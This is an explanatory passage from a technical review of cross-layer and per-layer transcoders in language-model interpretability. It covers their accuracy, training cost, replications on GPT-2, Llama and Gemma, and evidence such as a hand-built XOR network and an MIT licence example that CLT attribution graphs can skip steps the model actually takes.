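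Ameisen and colleagues say the CLT is unfaithful to the model here, to the extent that the model contains the exchange. Neither score would detect the problem. A path that skips Denmark still starts at an embedding and passes only through features, so it counts as fully explained, and it loses less to error nodes than the longer path would. Higher scores therefore show that a graph has fewer gaps, but not that its steps match the model's.

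### How closely the transcoders match the model

The scores apply to graphs with error nodes. Without error nodes, the best CLT for the 18-layer model matched the model's next-token predictions 50% of the time. CLTs with more features match more often, and PLTs match less often than CLTs with the same total number of features.

The largest CLT for each model had these reconstruction results:

| Model | Features | Reconstruction error | Active features per token (L0) |
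|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has about twice the error of the other CLT, even though it has three times as many features and uses more of them on each token. Most of Anthropic's published case studies use this less accurate CLT.

Ameisen and colleagues also used Claude to test how easy the features are to interpret. In one test, Claude saw the text that most strongly activated each of two features, then chose which feature a new example belonged to. In the other, it saw two prompts that differed in one important respect and guessed which had activated a feature. CLT features did better than PLT features on both tests, and both kinds of feature did far better than the model's own neurons, even when the researchers ignored the neurons' weaker activity.

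A CLT with good average results can still fail completely on particular prompts. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph didn't show where the refusal came from. Such text is rare in training data, which is probably why the CLT had no features for it.

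Adding features to a CLT reduces its error, but the features also tend to be narrower. Ameisen and colleagues saw this when they looked for a feature for saying "during" across twelve prompts. In a CLT with 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest CLT, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. A larger CLT can therefore fill gaps in a graph but leave the researcher with more nodes to group by hand.

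### The cost of training

A CLT needs more parameters per feature than a PLT because its features have more decoder vectors. A PLT feature has one, while a CLT feature has, on average, about one for every two layers in the model.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the resources needed to train CLTs for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. The last row below, which isn't from their paper, is the number of features multiplied by the average number of vectors per feature and the width of the residual stream.

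| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Arithmetic operations | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| Hours on one Nvidia H100 chip | about 210 | about 3,844 |
| Weights in the CLT | about 67 billion | about 400 billion |

The CLT for the smaller model would have more than 20 times as many weights as the model it explains. PLTs with the same 2 million features would have about 9 billion weights. The computation required also rises steeply with model size. The larger run uses 2.5 times as many features, 3 times as many tokens, and about 2.4 times as many weights per feature. Together, these multiply the computation by 18.

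A fair comparison should therefore give both kinds of transcoder the same budget. In the 18-layer model, an average CLT feature has ten vectors and a PLT feature has two, so a CLT with the same number of weights as a PLT can have only a fifth as many features. Ameisen and colleagues report that with equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about equally well on others. CLTs need far fewer features for the same performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature takes. They conclude that CLTs are at least as useful for understanding circuits as PLTs trained with the same compute, and probably more so.

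This is a better result than in 2024, when acausal crosscoders needed about twice as much compute as separate SAEs to reach the same loss. But the two comparisons use different dictionaries and measures, so restricting each feature to reading one layer may not be the reason for the improvement.

CLTs also take more effort to train than PLTs, even when the computation is equal. PLTs can train one layer at a time, but a CLT has to train on all layers together, usually with its features spread over many chips. According to Ameisen and colleagues, each chip does the same amount of arithmetic for both kinds, but in a model with L layers, the CLT sends L times as much data over the network. Storage is another obstacle, since a billion tokens of activations from every layer of Llama 3.2 1B take up more than 130 terabytes.

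CLT-Forge, an open library by Draye and colleagues, addresses some of these problems. It stores activations at lower precision and compresses them, which reduced the space needed for 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to 4. The lower precision introduces a 12.5% error in the stored activations. The library also skips the decoder vectors of inactive features once few enough features are active. Ameisen and colleagues had not done this, but estimated that it could cut a CLT's computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers.

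With this library, Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips, or 136 chip-hours. The assumptions behind the Gemma estimates give only about 20 chip-hours for a run of this size. Groups without a large company's infrastructure will probably need several times the compute estimated in the table.

### Tests on open models

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind repeated the comparison on open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published the results in a 2025 review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features. The review isn't fully independent, since Lindsey and Ameisen also led the original work at Anthropic, but several of the groups wrote their own code.

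For GPT-2 small, the researchers gave the CLTs 32,768 features per layer and the PLTs 131,072, so that both had roughly the same number of weights. They measured replacement scores on 260 prompts at different levels of sparsity. CLTs generally scored higher when a few hundred features or fewer were active per token, which is the range that matters for readable graphs, but the researchers add that PLTs were "not dramatically worse". CLTs also scored higher on Llama 3.2 1B.

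The smaller gap may be consistent with the telephone example, where the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for PLTs. That example is a single prompt, and both kinds of transcoder had the same number of features, so the CLT had about five times as many weights. GPT-2 small also has only 12 layers, which leaves less room for long chains.

The Neuronpedia review also covers designs that need fewer resources and might have the same benefits. One is the skip transcoder, a PLT with an added linear map like the one in Gemma Scope 2. The map can carry an earlier feature's vector into a later layer's output, so the feature has an effect there without a separate decoder vector for that layer. If CLTs did well only because MLPs relay many features nearly linearly, skip transcoders should do about as well.

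On GPT-2 small, PLTs with a linear map had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs but no better replacement scores. On Llama 3.2 1B, they had some advantage over ordinary PLTs, though less than CLTs did. The researchers suspect that the linear map also passes on errors from earlier layers. They list as open questions why cross-layer connections help and what those connections correspond to in the model. This gap is important because the usual explanation for the benefit is that several MLPs amplify a concept or compute it together.

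Another design, the incremental CLT, shares decoder vectors between features that write to the same layer. Each feature has one encoder and one decoder at every layer, and its activity at a given layer is the sum of what all its encoders up to that layer detected. An incremental CLT takes no more computation than a PLT with the same number of features. Incremental CLTs performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of weights, and with a skip connection added, they matched ordinary CLTs. The researchers were still studying why.

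Draye and colleagues also trained GPT-2 skip transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions directly closer to the original model's. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the two models' outputs, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell too, from 0.723 to 0.705. A transcoder can get better at imitating the model's output while its graphs become slightly less complete, so neither measure can replace the other. The researchers tried training on the replacement score itself, but the results were unstable.

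Draye and colleagues' CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B reached a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. Both are well above the values in Anthropic's telephone example, but the models have fewer layers and the prompts differ, so the higher scores don't mean the CLTs are better. Draye and colleagues present the scores as evidence that their library reproduces earlier results, and they don't compare the CLTs with PLTs.

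The groups disagree about whether the training tokens for CLTs need to be shuffled. Shuffling requires storing huge numbers of activations, but Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs became significantly worse without it. In the Neuronpedia review, training without shuffling was less stable but hardly changed the final performance. If that holds for larger models, most of the storage problem disappears.

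### CLTs for images

A CLT's advantage over PLTs should depend on how far its features' influence extends beyond their own layer. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues measured this in two versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. CLIP's 12-layer image transformer divides an image into patches and uses one token for each patch, plus one that collects information about the whole image.

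The CLTs typically explained 89% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The researchers also calculated how much of each reconstruction came from the features that read each layer. For patch tokens, most of the reconstruction came from features that read the same layer as the MLP, while the reconstruction for the whole-image token used features from many earlier layers.

On patch tokens, the CLTs worked much like PLTs, so the two should perform about equally well there. The extra decoder vectors seem to matter more for the token that summarises the image. In language models, CLTs may likewise improve on PLTs a lot at some token positions and hardly at all at others, but averages over whole graphs can't show this.

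Chatzoudis and colleagues also replaced CLIP's MLP outputs with the CLT's reconstructions. CLIP's image classification accuracy held up when they replaced the outputs only in the later layers, or in all layers but only for the whole-image token.

### Which kind researchers use

Anyone who wants to trace a circuit without training transcoders first depends on what others have released. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open library that builds attribution graphs from either kind and list the ready-made transcoders that work with it:

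| Model | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | yes |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | yes | no |

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 has since added CLTs, but only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

The available CLTs can reproduce some of Anthropic's findings. Hanna and colleagues replicated the Dallas example on Gemma 2 2B, a small model, using a CLT with 2.5 million features. The graph included Texas features as an intermediate step, and swapping them for California features changed the answer to "Sacramento".

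CLTs are still uncommon in circuit research. In March 2026, Draye and colleagues described the use of CLTs as limited and named two studies, Goodfire's work on how GPT-2 compares years and an analysis of how models handle several languages. Studies of larger open models tend to use PLTs. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used PLTs for Qwen 3, which has no CLTs in the circuit-tracer list.

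Availability and training demands are probably the main reasons for this choice. Hanna and colleagues agree that CLTs give sparser circuits but call them more challenging to train. The joint review found only a moderate loss from using PLTs. Researchers who choose PLTs still have to recognise and group the repeated features themselves.

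## Can a shorter path leave out steps the model takes?

When Lindsey and colleagues proposed tracing a feature straight back to an early layer, they warned that the simplified causal account probably differs from the steps the model takes. The exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features, which the CLT graph hides, may be one such difference. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement model reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues note that a CLT with no error on its training text could still have learned a different function, with large errors on unfamiliar inputs.

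### Perturbation tests

Researchers can look for such differences by changing something inside the model and checking whether the effects match the graph. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how much each later feature changed. The graph's influence scores predicted these changes fairly well, with a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.72.

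Some of this agreement is automatic. When attention patterns are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a product of fixed vectors, so the original model will almost certainly reproduce it. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. Switching off A will almost always weaken B, so the informative results are the effects on C and the word.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the original model with the whole local replacement model. They changed the residual stream at one token position in three ways: along a feature's encoder vector, in a random direction, or by altering a feature in an earlier layer. They then measured how the activations of each model differed from an undisturbed run. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal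 length with a cosine of 0.8 have a squared error of

2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

so the replacement model's response was probably about the right size at that point, but some 37 degrees off in direction.

The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The direction gradually became less accurate, and the size could be very inaccurate, especially with larger CLTs. The researchers suspect that normalisation is the cause. When a change makes the residual stream vector longer, the original model divides by a larger number, but the local replacement model keeps using the old one.

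Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs. Their directions were similarly accurate, and their squared error was lower one layer after the change. In the largest dictionaries, though, their errors then grew slightly faster. By this measure, sharing features across layers does not make a replacement model much less faithful.

However, the test could easily miss a skipped step. Suppose the model computes B from A and then C from B, while the CLT writes both B and C directly from A. Changing A then changes B and C in both models, so their results match. The results would differ only after a change to B itself, which affects C in the original model but not in the replacement. The test may not make this change, because two of its three kinds of perturbation use features the CLT has already learned, and the third, a random direction, has almost no component along B.

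The interventions in Anthropic's case studies are coarser. The researchers usually changed a group of features together, checked whether the effects went in the predicted direction, and used the layers where the effect was largest. To change the model's answer, they often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original activity, because setting them to zero did too little.

### Counting an effect twice

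Adding a cross-layer feature's decoder vectors at every layer can count its effect twice, and the error can be large. Suppose layer 1 writes a chess vector of length 1, and the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 each detect it and add half of what is already there. They add 0.5 and 0.75, for a total of 2.25. A CLT feature that reads layer 1 learns to write 1, 0.5 and 0.75 at the three layers. If a researcher adds those vectors during a run on a prompt without chess, the model's own MLPs respond as well:

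| Layer | Vector the researcher adds | MLP's own response | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 3.75 |

The chess vector ends up two thirds too long, and the excess would keep growing over more layers.

Constrained patching, as Ameisen and colleagues call it, holds precomputed MLP outputs fixed and gives the correct 2.25. But it also blocks genuine responses within the layers it covers. If it covers layers 1 to 5 and the change activates a feature at layer 3, that feature can't affect the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5.

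Constrained patching is a weak check for skipped steps because, within the patched range of layers, the researcher inserts whatever the CLT predicts. If the CLT wrongly writes C directly from A, the experiment does the same, and C appears whether or not the model would have produced it that way. A variant called iterative patching recalculates the features inside the range, so it includes their effects on each other, but only as the CLT predicts them. Errors also build up with each round of encoding and decoding.

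### A network with two known steps

Nobody has a complete list of the steps in a real language model, so it is hard to prove that a CLT has left one out. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The network has two MLP layers with a residual stream and no attention. Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs:

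e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One neuron in the second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The other pair works the same way, so i is 1 only if both pairs differ:

| a, b, c, d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, −1, +1, +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
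| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to complicate matters.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and per-layer transcoders for comparison. Both methods reproduced each layer's outputs perfectly. The second per-layer transcoder read only e, f, g and h, and its features were active only when the answer was true, like the neuron it replaced.

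With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active features in the second layer and used only eight in the first. Four each detected one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the matching intermediate values.

A single feature can recognise a whole combination because the inputs are so limited. For example,

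ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

is 1 for the inputs +1, −1, +1, −1 and 0 for the other fifteen. The CLT is in effect a lookup table. Its circuit graph would run directly from the inputs to the answer, although the real network computes the answer only from e, f, g and h. If the second layer can't read those four values, i is always 0.

### Why training favours the shortcut

The CLT's loss depends on how well the CLT reconstructs the MLP outputs and how few features it uses, but not on whether its steps match the model's. When the answer is true, a description that follows the network needs at least one active feature in each layer, while the lookup table needs only one in total.

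That feature needs an extra decoder vector for the second layer, but once a feature is active, the extra vector doesn't count toward TopK's limit on active features and adds almost nothing to Anthropic's tanh penalty.

The same incentive leads a CLT to merge the repeated work of several layers into one feature, which is why people use CLTs. Lange and colleagues conclude that, in the current design, handling cross-layer superposition efficiently may be fundamentally in tension with faithfulness.

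The shortcut is only worthwhile, though, if a few early features can predict the later result. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, 1,024 combinations would make the answer true. A lookup table would need a feature for each, while a two-step network would still need only 21 neurons. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be impractical for larger problems, in which case a CLT would have to learn the intermediate steps. A shortcut probably needs the fewest features for fixed phrases, since there is just one sequence to recognise.

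### Signs of the shortcut in language models

If CLTs take such shortcuts in real models, early layers should have more active features than later ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, using 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of web text. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features per token (L0) as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly in the same way had a similar L0 at every layer, so the imbalance doesn't come from the activations alone.

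Having fewer active features in later layers (a lower L0) could still come from legitimate merging. If an early feature replaces several later ones that only amplify it, the later layers need fewer active features. The L0 counts would be the same if the early feature had skipped a step, so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

The pattern also differs in a larger model, where the last layers still get few features but the first layer does not dominate. *Cross-Layer TopK* lets the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base share 360 active features per token. The middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, get the most, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16, while the last layer gets 0.9. A JumpReLU CLT for the same model also peaked at layer 16. The early layers get more features than their difficulty would suggest (13.8 at layer 3, for example), which the paper attributes to the advantage of extra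 decoders that Lange and colleagues describe.

Lange and colleagues then examined attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using a publicly available CLT and Google's per-layer transcoders. The prompts were a mix of memorised texts, hand-written examples and random sentences. For each graph, they added up, layer by layer, the positive edges leading directly to the most likely next token. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew roughly evenly with depth. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from features that read the first two layers.

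Part of this difference follows from how the graphs assign credit. If a CLT feature reads layer 1 and writes to layer 20, its whole contribution counts towards layer 1, so credit would shift to the early layers even when later layers only amplify a concept. The two sets of dictionaries also come from different groups, so other differences in training may have contributed. A CLT for the same model did capture the Texas step between Dallas and Austin, so CLTs don't leave out every intermediate step.

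### The MIT licence

Lange and colleagues' most detailed example is a sentence from the widely copied MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The question is whether the model has only memorised the sentence or also uses general knowledge of grammar.

The graph from per-layer transcoders suggests that two groups of late-layer features contribute to the prediction of "sell". One group promotes all forms of the word, such as "sell", "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in that form. Together they push the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%.

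The researchers tested the verb-list features on other text. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists, and in none of 20 control prompts. Setting them to −0.7 times their usual activity made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In a made-up licence, the same change moved the prediction towards words like "publishing" and "printing". So these features also affect grammar in text other than the memorised one.

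The CLT graph had no counterpart to them. It had a feature for saying "sell" and another for the commas in this particular list, but their inputs came mainly from features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active on almost everything. A researcher with only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the sentence and that general grammar played no part.

One reader objected that the CLT may just have missed a feature here, as any dictionary of limited size will. Lange and colleagues replied that the loss encourages such misses, and that they were working on more cases. The error nodes could help show which explanation is right. If the CLT missed the verb-list features, their effect on the prediction should come from error nodes in the late layers. If the CLT skipped the step, that effect should come from early features, through their later decoder vectors.

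Lange and colleagues also admit that the CLT's account could be correct, and that the per-layer transcoders could be adding steps the model doesn't take. The steering results make this less likely, because they come from changes to the model itself. But they show only that the verb-list features *can* change the answer, not how much the model relied on them for the licence.

### Whether correct predictions are enough

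Another reader questioned whether a skipped step matters if the CLT still predicts what the model will do on new inputs. In the XOR network, this reader suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1. With a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the network gives e = 2 and the rest of the first layer 0, so

i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1

A lookup table made of four features like the one above would give 0, since 2 + 1 + 0 − 3 = 0. The difference between the two methods is invisible on the training inputs but appears immediately outside them. (The trained CLT could behave differently, since its weights needn't match this example.)

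Lange and colleagues agree that the test would be useful but think faithfulness requires more. For example, two programs can multiply numbers correctly for every input, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, but neither accurately describes how the other works.

This doesn't matter to a researcher who only needs to predict answers and could use either program in place of the other, but it does matter to one who wants to find and change an intermediate result, which can't be done with a graph that has no node for it. Researchers also can't rule out a missing step just because two replacements perform similarly. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs in an image model, its classification accuracy was very similar with CLTs and per-layer transcoders.

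### Per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful

A per-layer transcoder can't skip a layer, but it can still compute that layer's output in the wrong way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a network that returns the absolute value of each input separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, with 1 in the first three dimensions and 0 in the rest. The transcoder learned an extra feature for that point, because one active feature could replace three. The network itself has no such feature. It handles every dimension separately, so raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 changes only the first output, whereas the extra feature by itself would raise all three.

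Olah argues that per-layer transcoders have to predict the model's real activations after every layer, which limits how much their computation can differ from the model's. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have the same list in memory after every step are probably the same program.

This protection is weaker for a CLT. Suppose a program had a table showing what the list looks like after each sorting step, for every starting order. It could match a real sorting program's memory at every step without sorting anything. The CLT for the XOR network does much the same, since it predicts both layers' outputs perfectly but computes the second layer's output directly from the inputs.

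There is also evidence of unfaithfulness in real per-layer transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Some features closely match a single neuron of the original MLP in both what they read and write. These features account for around half of all feature activity in the late layers, and much more in some Gemma 3 models.

The paper compares each transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The features that match neurons account for most of the agreement. The other features match the MLP's Jacobian poorly, vary more between training runs, and stay closer to their random starting values. They may still detect real concepts, but they are a less reliable description of how the layer computes its output.

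A graph from per-layer transcoders therefore can't be used as the ground truth for judging a CLT's graph. When the two differ, as they do on the MIT licence, only an experiment on the original model can show which is closer to what the model does.

### How to test a shortened path

Lange and colleagues propose a test that removes what an earlier layer wrote from the input of a later MLP, but leaves it in the residual stream for the rest of the model. If the later MLP still writes its part of the concept, the two layers were working in parallel, and one feature can fairly represent both. If the later MLP's contribution disappears, it depended on the earlier layer's result.

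In the "red square" example, where two layers each write half of a feature, layer 11 would still write its half, but in the XOR network the answer would disappear.

However, the test can't distinguish a skipped step from ordinary amplification, because an amplifying layer also stops amplifying a concept when it can't read it. Lange and colleagues suggest also comparing the directions the two layers write, and they count the earlier one as a separate intermediate feature if the two are nearly perpendicular. But Lindsey and colleagues found that MLPs often relay the same concept in a quite different direction, so this isn't conclusive either. Checking whether the two directions are active on the same text would help.

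Other warning signs take less work to check. The graph has probably left something out if the CLT has no active features at a layer where the model's neurons are clearly active, or if disabling a neuron changes the answer even though the graph shows no role for that neuron's layer.

### Changes to training

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to add up the norms of a feature's decoder vectors across layers, instead of concatenating the vectors and taking a single norm. This is meant to remove the reduction in penalty that a feature gets for writing to several layers. They hadn't trained such a CLT, but a reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how L0 varied between layers. The reader also reported that the decoder norms became more uneven, which made the tanh penalty harder to calibrate.

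The tanh itself may explain the disappointing result. With an activity of 1, decoder norms of 1 and c at 1, the penalties are

| | Vectors joined | Norms added |
|---|---|---|
| One feature writing to four layers | tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 | tanh(4) ≈ 1.00 |
| Four features writing to one layer each | 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05 | 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05 |

The single feature still incurs about a third of the penalty. Adding the norms removes its advantage only if the penalty keeps rising in proportion to them, as it did in the 2024 crosscoders. However, that older penalty can shrink real but weak decoder vectors to zero.

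Another option is to discourage large differences in L0 between layers, but this could force a CLT to learn spurious features for layers that do little. *Cross-Layer TopK* includes a CLT with exactly ten active features in every layer. Its reconstruction error was 27.6%, compared with 27.1% when the layers shared the same total freely, and its replacement score was 0.577 instead of 0.617. These losses are small, but the paper doesn't test whether the added late features restore skipped steps. The lower replacement score isn't necessarily bad, since a CLT can raise its score by skipping steps.

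Researchers could also limit how far each feature can write, such as to its own layer and the next four. In an 80-layer model, this would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to 390, so training would take much less compute. An early feature could no longer skip most of the model, but it could still skip steps within its five-layer window, which is wide enough to contain both steps of the XOR network. A concept that the model amplifies over 36 layers would need at least eight features, so some of the old chains of features would return. Researchers experimented with windowed crosscoders in 2024 but found no natural window size that would resolve this trade-off.

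Demou and colleagues contrast such windows with their own random masking, which encourages features to depend on more layers. The two methods have opposite aims, and finding features shared across more layers won't necessarily make circuits more faithful.

Other proposals compare the dictionary with the model's inner workings during training. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. Computing the full matrices would be very expensive, so the penalty uses random vectors v:

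penalty = average of ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

In the absolute-value network, this removed the feature for the repeated point, but some of the remaining features were still slightly off. Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly in real models, because neurons that represent several features at once add small effects to it that a good description should leave out.

A version for CLTs could expose the shortcut in the XOR network. When the answer is true, the real second layer's output changes with e, f, g and h, while the CLT's second-layer features stay inactive. Lange and colleagues suggest a related approach, rewarding features whose activity follows that of real neurons in the same layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports progress in this direction for per-layer transcoders, where changes to training produced features that are combinations of a few neurons,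 with little loss of reconstruction accuracy.
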